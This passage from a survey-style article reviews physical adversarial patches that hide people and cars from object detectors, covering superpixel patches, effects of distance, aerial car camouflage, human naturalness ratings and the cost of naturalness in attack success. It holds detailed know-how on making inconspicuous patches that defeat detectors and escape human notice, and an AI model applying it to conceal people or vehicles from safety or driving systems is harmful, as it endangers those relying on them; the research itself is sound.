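| Superpixels applied only after optimization | 30.64% |
| AdvPatch | 24.97% |
| 4,000 superpixels during optimization | 22.23% |
| 3,600 superpixels during optimization | 16.28% |

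Patches optimized with flat regions performed better than AdvPatch, but flattening a finished patch gave a worse result than AdvPatch. Optimizing with flat regions can find regions that still work after their colours are averaged, while flattening a patch afterwards removes detail that the attack may depend on.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. The closest control is the patch that left AP at 44.60%, because it omits the printability score, as the superpixel patches do. But that patch did nearly 20 points worse than AdvPatch, and dropping a constraint should not have that effect, which suggests that results vary considerably from run to run. The two superpixel patches also came from a sweep over 36 region counts and several other settings, which gave many chances to find a strong patch.

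In the sweep, patches with fewer than about 1,000 regions failed. Success improved sharply at around 1,000 regions and did not keep improving beyond that. The sweep also compared patches with and without a TV penalty, which made little difference to patches that already consisted of flat regions.

The superpixel patches did not outperform AdvPatch on every detector. On the small model YOLOv5s, AdvPatch lowered AP to 33%, while the superpixel patches lowered it to 38% and 44%. On the three largest YOLOv5 models and Faster R-CNN, the superpixel patches lowered AP more than AdvPatch did, but still left it between 62% and 78%.

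### Screens and cardboard cut-outs

Bagley and colleagues compared patches in front of a camera by mounting a screen on life-size cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities. This let them switch patches without changing the pose, position or lighting, which is almost impossible with people and paper patches. They moved the camera from 2 to 9 metres away and averaged the detector's highest score from each frame, using a black screen and random noise as controls.

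Bagley and colleagues report that the superpixel patches lowered the score more than AdvPatch did at most distances. All the optimized patches tended to have less effect at greater distances, although the curves had large, unexplained spikes. If the superpixel patches did better because shrinking weakens them less, their advantage should grow with distance, but the paper does not show that it does.

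A screen also avoids the colour errors of printing and produces its own light, so these tests are less demanding than tests with printed patches. Even so, the patches transferred so poorly to other detectors in the camera tests that the paper gives no figures for those detectors. When real people carried printed patches, both the superpixel design and AdvPatch worked only some of the time and failed in most pictures where the person turned or moved to one side.

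### Reconstructed scenes

Yuan and Zhang varied distance by rendering reconstructions of real scenes. They photographed each scene from many angles and rebuilt it as a cloud of small coloured blobs, a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting. After attaching a patch to an object in the reconstruction, they could render the scene from any position. They optimized each patch using a single starting view and measured distance as a multiple of the distance in that view.

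Success was highest near the starting distance and declined outside a range around it. Larger patches succeeded more often but had the same limitation. Yuan and Zhang tried TV weights of 0, 0.5, 2.5 and 5. With higher weights, the success rate stayed slightly higher as the camera moved away from the starting distance, which is consistent with the smoothness argument.

Simulated blur achieved almost nothing without geometric changes such as rotation, perspective and scaling. Adding blur, noise, compression and camera downscaling to those changes widened the range of distances over which a patch worked. Resistance to blur seems to help only once a patch can withstand changes of viewpoint.

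The reconstructions are least reliable at long range, where smoothness should matter most. In photographs taken nearly head-on from beyond 3 metres, real prints succeeded 25% of the time, while the reconstructions predicted 42% and pasting a flat image of the patch into the scene predicted 14%. Yuan and Zhang therefore concentrate on near and middle distances, so their results do not establish how much smoothness helps a distant patch.

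### Cars seen from above

Aerial images test patches at much greater distances. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) tried to hide cars from a version of YOLOv3 trained on overhead images. They put a printed patch of 119 by 84 centimetres on the roof, or laid three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, on the ground around the car. They photographed the cars from a tenth-floor balcony 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres. Their loss includes a TV penalty.

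Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, optimized patches of the same sizes and presented physical results that they credit to Du and colleagues. The results are ratios of the detector's average score for a car with the patch to its average score without it. From 40 metres, roof patches gave ratios between 0.20 and 0.34, while the strips gave 0.43 and 0.75. From 60 metres, roof patches gave ratios between 0.21 and 0.75. The places, cars and lighting also changed, so distance may explain little of the wider spread at 60 metres.

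These heights are less extreme than they sound because the patches were large. At 60 metres, the roof patch appears as long as a half-metre patch is wide at 25 metres, well within the range where the patch by Cheng and colleagues worked. From 40 metres, however, the strips appear no wider than a half-metre patch at 100 metres.

In Woo and Lee's digital tests, the strips reduced the detector's score by 86% and the roof patch reduced it by 73%. The roof patch did better in the physical tests, which Woo and Lee attribute to placement, since a roof patch moves with the car while strips on the ground can end up out of line with it. The strips' narrowness may also have contributed, because a camera blurs across their width and mixes their colours with the road's.

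Woo and Lee also varied the TV weight for the strips and kept the rest of the method the same. They did this only in digital images, with one patch for each weight in the table.

| TV weight | Average reduction in the detector's score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 1 | 81% |
| 2.5 | 79% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 5.5 | 73% |
| 20 | 54% |
| 40 | 47% |

Random strips reduced the score by 21%, and strips optimized without the penalty did only slightly better. A moderate penalty weight more than doubled the effect, but a large one removed much of that gain. At a weight of 40, the strips were almost a single colour but still worked better than those optimized without the penalty.

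This is a much larger benefit than Yuan and Zhang found. These tests involved no printing, so the benefit must come from the optimization itself or from shrinking the pictures in software, although Woo and Lee describe the penalty as a balance between printability and strength. Cars are small in aerial images, and the program reduces each picture to 256 by 256 pixels before running the detector. Many pixels in the strips may therefore have received little or no gradient and kept their random starting colours, which a TV penalty would smooth away.

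### How coarse a patch should be

The minimum of about 1,000 regions that Bagley and colleagues found cannot apply at every distance. The printed patch by Cheng and colleagues hid people in 93% of pictures at 21 metres. With the camera in the earlier example, a sheet of that size would cover only about 12 by 17 input pixels at that distance, giving the detector roughly 200 colour values. A few hundred regions can evidently be enough if they are optimized for that distance. Many people in the sweep's photographs probably appeared larger, and larger figures take more detail to hide.

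The best coarseness therefore depends on how large the patch and the person appear in the image, and hence on distance. None of these studies has tested this by printing patches of varying coarseness and photographing each one over a long range of distances. Bagley and colleagues varied the number of regions, and Woo and Lee varied the TV weight, but only in digital tests.

If the camera is at a single known distance, an attacker could match the size of the patch's regions to what the camera can resolve there. A patch that must work over a range of distances needs coarse shapes for the far end and finer ones for the near end, which are difficult to combine. Cheng and colleagues optimized the two separately, but their patch still failed more often than it succeeded at 5 and 9 metres.

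## How natural people find these attacks, 2023 to 2026

Researchers meant many of these patterns to look ordinary, but few had asked people whether they did. Li, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 48 physical attacks in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (2023). Papers had presented 20 of these attacks as natural or stealthy. By their count, 11 of those 20 papers included no experiment to support the claim, and only five had tested it on people. Their supplement lists an evaluation for only six of the 20, so as many as 14 may have had none. The share of attacks presented as natural or stealthy rose from 7 of 22 before 2020 to 13 of 26 from 2020 on.

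The user studies were hard to compare. Duan and colleagues showed 130 people altered images one at a time. The viewers called AdvCam's images natural and realistic 80.7% of the time, compared with 77.3% for faint perturbations and 19.0% for an unconstrained patch. Because the study included no unaltered photographs, we can't tell how close AdvCam came to looking real. *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (2021) introduced DAS, a car camouflage meant to escape human attention. In its user study, 106 people scored several camouflages from 1 to 10. The paper reports naturalness of 60.4% for DAS, 43.4% for an earlier attack called MeshAdv and 40.6% for UPC. In both studies, the researchers' own method scored highest.

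### Rating cars in a driving simulator

Li and colleagues used the CARLA simulator to test five attacks (AdvCam, UPC, DAS, MeshAdv and CAMOU) under the same conditions. They rendered a car with each attack's pattern and, for comparison, a plain car and one painted with a harmless picture. Each of these seven versions appeared in 384 views, which combined two backgrounds, day and night, 32 camera angles and distances of 5, 8 and 10 metres. The resulting dataset, Physical Attack Naturalness (PAN), contains 2,688 images.

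The 126 participants each rated 320 images. They looked at each image for 2.5 seconds while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, then scored its naturalness from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Plain cars averaged 3.93, and the most natural attack, MeshAdv, averaged 2.77. MeshAdv scored higher than AdvCam, UPC and DAS even though they imitate a picture and it doesn't, so starting from a natural image evidently doesn't guarantee a natural-looking car. The 2021 study ranked MeshAdv and DAS in the opposite order.

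Li and colleagues' instructions may have affected the scores. According to the supplement, they told participants to judge whether a picture was "natural and beautiful", so someone who disliked a paint job could give it a low score even if it looked real. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026), in which people rated manipulated faces, shadows and reflections, warns that a general question about naturalness may measure photographic taste. To avoid this, the study gave participants illustrated instructions on what to examine.

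People also disagreed a good deal. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.22, rising to 0.34 after Li and colleagues removed the least consistent ratings. Averaging makes the scores steadier. If r = 0.34 describes single raters, the reliability of an average of k = 10 ratings is

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}=\frac{3.4}{4.06}\approx 0.84$$

The averages are thus much more dependable than individual opinions, although discarding inconsistent ratings makes the agreement look better than it was.

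### What changed the ratings

Li and colleagues replaced the pictures used by three attacks with a picture of a cat, which people rated the most natural. This raised the naturalness ratings by 8.09% for UPC, 6.01% for AdvCam and 5.04% for DAS. None of the three had an average rating above 2.77, so the gain was at most about 0.2 points, less than a fifth of the gap between the ratings for MeshAdv and a plain car.

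A picture that looks natural on its own may look odd on a car. In a separate test with 28 people, the group asked which pictures would look most natural on a car preferred the cat, a dog and Pikachu, while the group that judged the pictures alone preferred a flower, a bird and the cat. A generator trained on natural photographs can therefore produce a convincing flower that still looks out of place on a car.

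Viewing conditions changed naturalness ratings by up to 34.73%, more than the choice of picture did. Cars looked more natural in brighter light and from further away. Camera angle also affected the ratings, but the background made no significant difference. Distance probably hides a pattern's oddities from people much as it hides fine detail from a camera. A coarse pattern that still works from far away may therefore be less conspicuous at that distance than a close-range test would suggest.

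The conditions affected some attacks more than others. UPC looked more natural than AdvCam overall, but less natural at 10 metres and from some angles. A study that shows each attack from a single view can therefore rank the attacks incorrectly. Li and colleagues propose a shorter test with ten views per pattern, chosen to reproduce the ranking from the full dataset.

Participants gave lower naturalness ratings when their gaze was more concentrated or stayed more on the car. Li and colleagues suggest that patterns that guide the gaze elsewhere might look more natural, but it is equally possible that people stare at a car because it looks odd. DAS did not produce a distinctive gaze pattern, although its designers meant it to escape attention.

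The supplement also compares naturalness with success against ResNet-152, a classifier that Li and colleagues did not use to make any of the patterns. They describe a generally inverse relationship, though some conditions made an attack both more natural and more effective. The relationship is weaker when only the attacks are compared. MeshAdv, the attack that people found most natural, was also the second strongest. It lowered classification accuracy from 77% to 38%, while DAS lowered it to 36%. Part of the inverse relationship may reflect the harmless cars, which look natural and are not optimized to mislead anything.

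### Automatic scores and what they miss

Collecting human ratings is slow, and an optimization needs a score that a computer can calculate at every step. Simple norms are a poor substitute for ratings. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that the L1 and L2 norms did not match how visible the changes were, so the researchers also checked the printed signs by eye when choosing them for a test track.

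The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares an image's local brightness, contrast and structure with those of the original. LPIPS compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two images. Both measures can give a neat new paint job a bad score just because it differs from the old one.

Li and colleagues trained a network on the PAN ratings to judge an image without an original. Their network, Dual Prior Alignment (DPA), gives a probability p to each rating from 1 to 5, and its predicted score is the average of the ratings weighted by those probabilities:

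$$\hat y=\sum_{\ell=1}^{5}\ell\,p_\ell$$

For one image, the training loss is

$$L=(\hat y-y)^2+8\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r)+3\,\|A-S\|^2$$

where y is the average human score and r the share of people who gave each rating. KL measures the difference between two probability distributions, so the second term penalizes a network that predicts the right average but misses how much people disagreed. A is a map of the areas that most influence the network's prediction, and S is a map of where people looked. Without the last term, a network may learn to judge the car from irrelevant details in the background.

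The table shows the rank correlation between several automatic scores and human ratings, where 1 means both rank the images in the same order. HyperIQA is an existing image-quality network that Li and colleagues retrained on PAN.

| Test images | DPA | HyperIQA | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cars, patterns included in training | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Simulated cars, pattern left out of training | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
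| Photographs of a toy car with printed patterns | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.27 |

Before the retraining, HyperIQA had a correlation of only 0.16 on the simulated cars, so the ratings contributed far more than DPA's design. But DPA was much less accurate on unfamiliar patterns and real photographs, which an attacker or defender would most want to judge.

Li and colleagues also added DPA's score to the loss for DAS. Eleven new participants rated the resulting patterns 18.93% higher than the original DAS patterns, and the attack became 2.7% more effective. The supplement gives the same 18.93% for two different weights, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

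### Hiding changes in busy texture

Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, optimize a patch to resemble the part of the photograph it replaces. They penalize a perceptual distance that takes local texture into account:

$$D(x,\hat x)=\frac{1}{hw}\sum_k \frac{|x_k-\hat x_k|}{\sigma_k+\lambda}$$

Here x is the original image, x̂ the altered one, h and w the patch's height and width, and λ a small constant that prevents division by zero. For each pixel, σ is the square root of the smaller of two standard deviations of colour, one among its horizontal neighbours and one among its vertical neighbours. If the smaller deviation is 0.01 in clear sky and 0.16 in foliage, σ is 0.1 in the sky and 0.4 in the foliage, so the same change counts four times as much in the sky. Using the smaller deviation also makes changes count more along vertical and horizontal edges, where colour varies in only one direction.

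The program places the patch where the classifier is sensitive and the image has a busy texture. At each step, it multiplies a pixel's red, green and blue values by the same factor, which changes the brightness but keeps the hue. The patches covered 14% of each image and made four ImageNet classifiers label the images "toaster" more than 99% of the time.

Dutta and Zhang showed 28 people with a machine-learning background pairs of clean and altered images. They could pick either image as altered, or say that both looked clean or both looked altered. They identified IAP's image 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for a patch that could change each colour value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Since people could answer "both clean" when unsure, the 4.2% does not prove that they saw no difference. Forcing them to pick one image would be a stricter test.

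Like an Lp norm, the distance doesn't distinguish speckle from a broad stain, and Dutta and Zhang acknowledge that a pixel can become unnaturally bright or dark beside its neighbours. This matters for printed patches because a camera may not capture fine speckle, even where busy texture hides it well from people. For their physical test, they started from a sticker picture instead of the scene behind it and got a 70% success rate on photographs of five kinds of object. The viewers had judged digital images, so their answers don't show how conspicuous the printed stickers were.

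### A language model as the judge

In *Unnoticed Yet Effective*, Xie, Ruan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, instead of human raters. Their car camouflage, UYE, starts from a pattern that matches the surrounding street scenes. They then optimized the pattern to divert a vision model's attention from the car, with penalties to keep the pattern smooth, close to the original and natural according to a perception evaluator.

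Xie and colleagues chose instructions for GPT-4o by comparing its scores with those of 20 volunteers. With a plain request, the correlation was 0.60. It rose to 0.93 when they told the model to find the object, describe it and then score it, and gave it examples of ordinary and conspicuous vehicles. The correlation is based on only seven averages, one for each type of camouflage, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o judges individual images well. Xie and colleagues then had GPT-4o score 5,000 images and trained a smaller network, the perception evaluator, to imitate its scores.

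Adding the evaluator to the full method raised GPT-4o's naturalness score from 4.63 to 5.86 and strengthened the attack, lowering YOLOv8's AP from 0.32 to 0.22. The higher naturalness score is weak evidence because the evaluator was trained to predict that score. Volunteers, whose ratings are more informative, gave UYE 6.0, DAS 2.6, UPC 5.8 and another camouflage, DAC, 6.1. UPC scored far above DAS, the reverse of the ranking in DAS's own study.

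GPT-4o also rated UYE's cars as more natural than unaltered ones, which scored only 5.23, whereas the human ratings in PAN put unaltered cars well ahead of every attack. GPT-4o may be giving higher scores to cars that blend in with the street, which is different from looking like an ordinary car. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes separate questions about how well a vehicle matches its surroundings and how natural it looks. Predictions from DeepGaze, a network that predicts where people look, also conflicted with GPT-4o's ratings, with UYE's cars expected to draw more attention than unaltered ones.

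Xie and colleagues printed the patterns on paper and stuck them to a toy truck. GPT-4o again rated UYE as more natural than the bare truck, 6.07 to 4.89. But UYE made the truck easier for YOLOv8 to detect, raising the detector's AP from 0.74 to 0.84. UYE still came first in the combined ranking because its high naturalness score made up for the weak attack.

### Noticing a pattern and suspecting an attack

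Participants in a rating study look directly at the pattern because a researcher asks them to, but a passer-by or driver might not notice it, or might notice it and not find it unusual.

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) used driving videos to test whether people noticed lane-like stripes cast on the road by sunlight shining through openings in a panel. The stripes went unnoticed by 80% of participants on a clear day and 85% on a wet road. The car moved at only about 8 to 10 kilometres an hour, so speed is unlikely to explain the result. These figures cover only the stripes, and the panel used to make them could itself attract attention.

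Drivers may be more alert to printed patterns than to faint digital ones. In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023), 80% of participants who saw an image of a physical patch said they would take over from the cruise control. Faint digital patches in highway videos were nearly imperceptible at the two subtler settings. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a still image gives people more time to look than a video does.

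A visible pattern can also seem harmless. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) describes patches that resemble dirt on the road. Without mentioning security, the researchers asked people when they would take over from an automated lane-keeping system. The two subtler versions of the patches seemed as innocent as clean road patches. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), researchers placed a misshapen traffic cone in street photographs. People found it at least as innocent as a normal cone and less suspicious than some harmless broken ones.

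Attacks on traffic signs can also look like ordinary wear. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), 32 people gave signs with simulated damage realism scores close to those of real signs. Stronger damage increased the attack's success but made the signs less similar to the originals.

The wording of a survey question can make people suspicious. To avoid hinting at an attack, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a study of altered traffic signs, asked people whether an image was likely to appear in daily life. For one type of image containing the word "STOP", 63% said yes. But 68% recognized it as a stop sign, so it failed as an attack meant to make software see a stop sign where people do not.

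*SCOOTER* (2025) instead asks people how confident they are that an image has been modified. Each participant rates both real and adversarial images, to measure how often they suspect unaltered ones, and attention checks are used to remove careless answers. This tests whether people can find a manipulation when they are looking for one. Drivers who haven't been warned would probably be less suspicious, so the results cannot replace those of the road studies.

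### Whether attackers need to be inconspicuous

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, questioned the common assumption in papers that a perturbation must be hard to see. They found no compelling example of a real system whose attacker would need a change that people cannot distinguish from the original. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which works in any light and requires no machine learning. An impersonator at a guarded checkpoint would do better with a disguise that also fools the guard than with glasses that fool only the software. A number plate that a camera misreads doesn't help much if people review the pictures.

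Researchers who design natural-looking attacks say that people spot conspicuous patterns and remove them. Li and colleagues give this as a reason to study naturalness, and Xie and colleagues argue that complex, conspicuous patterns reveal the attacker's intent. Neither study measures how often people would intervene.

Gilmer and colleagues distinguish a change that nobody can detect from an input that arouses no suspicion. A dog on a T-shirt can be perfectly visible, so it only has to look unsuspicious. They accept that requiring an attack to avoid suspicion makes sense in some settings, such as an entrance where guards watch for suspicious behaviour while cameras search for banned faces. They also grant that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny or take longer to discover.

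An ordinary look therefore matters most where someone is watching and can act. A driver can take over from a car heading for a strange patch, and a guard can stop a visitor who looks suspicious. An ordinary look can also make an attack last longer. A fallen stop sign affects traffic at once but is easy to notice and repair, whereas an altered sign that just looks worn might stay up for weeks.

Gilmer and colleagues' objection is stronger where nobody is watching or the attack needs to work only once. Nobody is there to notice a garish patch in front of an unattended camera, and few people would see a pattern on a car roof from the ground. Clothing falls in between, because a passer-by can't remove a stranger's loud T-shirt and has little reason to object to it, but a guard who knows about adversarial patches might object.

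Inconspicuous patches can also have an advantage when no human is watching, because some defences search for areas that stand out. Dutta and Zhang report that IAP succeeded 79% to 100% of the time in digital tests against six such defences, compared with 0% to 47% for an early unconstrained patch.

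## What naturalness costs in attack success, 2021 to 2026

In one strict sense, making a patch look natural can never help the attack. Let 𝒜 be the set of all printable patches, 𝒩 the natural-looking ones among them, and L the loss that the attacker minimizes. Then

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal{N}}L(P)\;\ge\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{A}}L(P)$$

because an attacker who may use any patch may also use a natural one. The gap between the two sides is the true cost of naturalness, and it cannot be negative.

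Nobody can directly measure the gap between the best unconstrained patch and the best natural one, because no search is sure to find either. Papers instead compare the patches that two searches happened to find. Suppose the best unconstrained patch has a loss of 1 and the best natural one a loss of 3, where lower loss means a stronger attack. If the first search stops at 6 and the second at 4, naturalness appears to reduce the loss by 2, when it actually raises the lowest achievable loss by 2. *Supplemental Materials for Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* reports that NAP's results depend on the starting code, so its search does not always find the best patch.

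The reported results are AP or ASR on new photographs, sometimes with a different detector or through a camera, rather than the loss itself. An unconstrained patch may reach a low loss partly by exploiting quirks of one model or fine detail that a camera doesn't capture, so a natural patch can do better in these tests without contradicting the inequality.

The inequality gives only the sign of the true loss in attack success. Hu and colleagues, who designed NAP, argued that detectors have already learned to ignore natural variation. If so, strong patches should be rare among natural pictures, and the loss should be substantial.

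### Both kinds of patch on the same photographs

Five papers compare natural and unconstrained patches on the INRIA Person dataset, which has 614 photographs for training and 288 for testing. Four introduced NAP, DAP, DM-NAP and DiffPatch. The fifth is *MVPatch* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). Like DAP, MVPatch penalizes a patch for differing from a chosen picture, but it attacks five YOLO detectors at once.

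Most of the papers use AdvPatch, the 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues, as the unconstrained baseline. DAP and MVPatch also offer a cleaner comparison, since they rerun their own methods without the term that makes the patch resemble a picture. All the figures below come from the INRIA test photographs. Rows that cover several detectors give the average of the published results.

| Natural method | Detector | Natural patch | Unconstrained patch | Patch size |
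|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | YOLOv2 | AP 12.1% | AP 2.1% (AdvPatch) | 20% of the person's box |
| DM-NAP | YOLOv2 | AP 11.6% | AP 2.7% (AdvPatch) | 30 × 40 cm in print |
| DAP | YOLOv2 | AP 19.5% | AP 2.1% (AdvPatch) | 0.6 on DAP's scale |
| DAP | YOLOv3-tiny | AP 6.5% | AP 2.5% (DAP, no similarity term) | 0.6 on DAP's scale |
| MVPatch, two pictures | The five it attacked | AP 25.0%, 28.9% | AP 16.9% (MVPatch, no similarity term) | – |
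| MVPatch, two pictures | Three others | AP 44.1%, 45.6% | AP 39.4% (MVPatch, no similarity term) | – |
| DiffPatch | YOLOv4-tiny | AP 9.2%, ASR 79.1% | AP 12.2%, ASR 56.8% (T-SEA) | Same area as a square at 0.2 |
| DiffPatch | Ten others | ASR 38.1% | ASR 38.0% (AdvPatch), 44.1% (T-SEA) | Same area as a square at 0.2 |

Turning on the similarity term weakened DAP by 4 points of AP and MVPatch by 5 to 12. NAP and DM-NAP did 9 or 10 points worse than AdvPatch on YOLOv2, a modest gap compared with the total effect. In NAP's test, mAP was 73% with a plain grey patch, and the natural patch lowered it from there by about 86% as much as AdvPatch did.

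NAP and DM-NAP lost nearly the same amount of attack success, but their patches differed greatly in how natural they looked. When Lin and colleagues, who designed DM-NAP, asked 114 people which patches looked natural, 69% said DM-NAP's did, 14% said NAP's did and 3% said AdvPatch did.

The first three rows are not fully independent. For every detector except YOLOv2, the AdvPatch results in the DM-NAP paper match those in the NAP paper to two decimal places, and the DAP paper also repeats NAP's figures. Much of the evidence therefore comes from a single copy of AdvPatch.

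Hu and colleagues made a separate NAP patch for each of the six detectors. The copy of AdvPatch was optimized on YOLOv2 alone, yet on every detector it outperformed the NAP patch made for that detector. When both patches were optimized on YOLOv2, AdvPatch reduced the average mAP on the other five detectors to 17%, and NAP reduced it to 41%. The natural-looking patch was thus 23 points less effective on those five detectors, compared with 10 points on YOLOv2.

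Zhou and colleagues could not reproduce such good transfer. Their AdvPatch left an average of 43% on the same five detectors. With MVPatch, the similarity term reduced attack success less on unfamiliar detectors than on the five under attack. Naturalness may therefore make a patch transfer worse or better, depending on which comparison is more typical.

### Tightening the constraint step by step

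Zhou and colleagues also varied the weight on resemblance to the picture from 1 to 3. They scored naturalness by how closely the patch resembled the picture, with 100 for an exact copy and 0 for a grey square or random noise.

| Weight | Naturalness score | Average mAP over eight detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 32.3% |
| 2 | 68 | 34.0% |
| 2.5 | 76 | 36.6% |
| 3 | 81 | 39.7% |
| Unaltered picture | 100 | 65.7% |

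The first 33 points of naturalness, enough for a rough likeness, weakened the attack by less than 2 points of mAP. The next 13, which made the likeness close, weakened it by nearly 6. Twenty participants generally found patches natural once the score passed 75, which is in the range where the attack weakened faster.

As the naturalness weight increased in the full sweep, mAP fell in three of the eight steps, by up to 1.3 points, meaning the attack got stronger. With an exact search, a heavier weight should not produce a stronger attack, so differences of about a point between settings mean little.

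Zhou and colleagues' main results also disagree with their sweep of similarity weights. They say that they used a weight of 2.5, for which the sweep lists an average mAP of 36.6%, but the better of their two main patches averages 32.2%, the sweep's result for a weight of 1.25. The method reached 25.4% with no similarity term, so naturalness raised mAP and so weakened the attack by about 7 points if the main results are right, or 11 if the sweep is.

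Guesmi and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they loosened the bound on a generator's latent values in a GAN attack on YOLOv3-tiny. Raising the largest permitted value from 1 to 100 lowered mAP from 23.4% to 13.2%, but made the patches unrealistic and conspicuous. When the optimization included noise, rotation and creases, the drop shrank to 8 points.

### DiffPatch against unconstrained patches

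Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *DiffPatch* that their patches rival or even surpass the best unnatural ones. They made a separate patch for each of 11 detectors, and each hid more people from its detector than AdvPatch did, by 10 to 33 percentage points. The comparison favours DiffPatch, because its patches were made with access to the detectors they attacked, while AdvPatch was made to attack YOLOv2, which was not among the 11.

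The comparison is fairer on detectors that neither patch was trained against. The DiffPatch design made for YOLOv4-tiny had an average ASR of 38.1% on the other ten detectors, and AdvPatch had 38.0%, so DiffPatch's natural look did not lower its attack success relative to AdvPatch.

DiffPatch and T-SEA, an unconstrained patch from 2023, both targeted YOLOv4-tiny. The natural-looking DiffPatch did better on that detector by both AP and ASR, on INRIA and three other photo datasets. This is consistent with the subset argument, because an unconstrained search could also have chosen the DiffPatch design. T-SEA's search did not find it, probably in part because its designers wanted a patch that works on other models.

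On other models, T-SEA was stronger than DiffPatch, with an average ASR of 44.1%. It reached 61% on YOLOv10s and 62% on YOLOv12s without access to either, while DiffPatch patches made for those two detectors reached 66% and 64%. DiffPatch's claim therefore holds in comparison with AdvPatch, and with T-SEA on a known model, but not with T-SEA on unfamiliar models.

Part of DiffPatch's success comes from covering people with a picture. On the ten unfamiliar detectors, the unaltered source picture had an average attack success rate of 26%, and a grey patch had 18%. Optimizing the picture added about 12 percentage points.

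The headline figures also come from running the method twice, using the first run's output as the starting picture for the second. On four detectors, the second run added 1 to 4 points of ASR but took 5 to 13 points off an automatic measure of how well the patch matched a description of the original picture. After one run, the ASR on YOLOv4-tiny was 75.5%, below NAP's 78.9%. The comparison with NAP thus depends on how much of the picture's appearance the attacker is willing to give up.

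### Diff-NAT and the best natural patches so far

Hu and colleagues expected few natural pictures to work as strong patches. Yan and colleagues argue that natural-looking patches were weak because earlier methods searched too narrowly, which is why Diff-NAT can change what its patch depicts.

On YOLOv2, Diff-NAT lowered AP to 4.37%, while PG-ECAP, the best earlier natural patch in the comparison, lowered it to 9.70%. On YOLOv3, Diff-NAT lowered AP to 22.87%, against 28.51% for DM-NAP. Diff-NAT also had the lowest AP on the other four detectors, by 1 to 7 points, when the patch was made by attacking the same detector it was tested on.

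Diff-NAT's main table includes no unconstrained patch, so it shows progress among natural patches but not how much attack success naturalness sacrifices. Results for the unconstrained AdvPatch on YOLOv2 range from 2.1% to 4.7% in the NAP, DM-NAP and MVPatch papers, and Diff-NAT's 4.37% falls inside that range. This suggests that the 10-point gap of 2021 between natural and unconstrained patches has mostly disappeared on YOLOv2. A gap remains on detectors the patch was not trained on, if the standard is the strong copy of AdvPatch in the NAP paper. Diff-NAT's YOLOv2 patch left an average AP of 34% on the other five detectors, which is better than NAP's 41% but far from that copy's 17%.

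A 2019 patch is also an easy baseline for a 2026 method. Diff-NAT benefits from a newer optimization method and a better generator. An unconstrained search with the same improvements might also have produced stronger attacks, but Yan and colleagues did not test this.

In a survey, 45 participants each chose the four most natural-looking patches from a set of 16, so random voting would give each patch about 25% of the possible votes. Diff-NAT's patch for YOLOv3 received 76%, twice the share of any other patch. Diff-NAT's five other patches were also among the top nine, but they received between 27% and 38%, not far above chance. Much of Diff-NAT's result therefore comes from one patch.

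The vote included no real photographs and no AdvPatch. Participants had to choose four patches whether or not any looked natural, so 76% means only that most people preferred that patch to its rivals, not that 76% would take it for an ordinary print.

### Why results from different papers do not line up

The same patch can get very different scores in different papers. The table shows AP or mAP for three methods, each on a single detector.

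| Method and detector | Original result | Results in later papers |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch on YOLOv2 | 25.5% | 2.1% (Hu and colleagues), 2.7% (Lin and colleagues), 4.7% (Zhou and colleagues) |
| NAP on YOLOv4-tiny | 8.7% | 13.7% (DiffPatch paper), 23.7% (Yan and colleagues), 57.5% (Zhou and colleagues) |
| DM-NAP on YOLOv4-tiny | 8.5% | 15.6% (DiffPatch paper), 23.2% (Yan and colleagues) |

*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) lists the original AdvPatch figure. Bagley and colleagues obtained almost the same result, 25.0%, in their own test. If 25% were the right figure for AdvPatch, NAP would have beaten it by 13 points. The spread between reruns is more than twice the usual estimate of how much naturalness reduces attack success.

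The natural methods all did worse in later papers than in the papers that introduced them. Careless testing need not be the reason, since the starting code alone can shift NAP's result by several points, and researchers usually tune their own method more than its rivals. They also mix new measurements with old ones. Yan and colleagues' results for NAP match the original paper on five detectors but differ on YOLOv4-tiny, presumably because they tested a different copy of that model. Their DAP result for YOLOv4-tiny is the one from the DAP paper. Diff-NAT would rank third on that detector instead of first if the comparison used the figures from the NAP and DM-NAP papers.

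Patch size matters as much as appearance. Hu and colleagues varied the size of a NAP patch in a test on YOLOv4-tiny:

| Size setting | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP | 74.6% | 36.8% | 17.3% | 5.9% | 1.6% |

Increasing the patch size from 0.2 to 0.25 lowered AP by 11 points, about as much as NAP's natural look raised it on YOLOv2. An attacker with room on the shirt could therefore offset the weaker attack of a natural-looking patch by printing it slightly larger.

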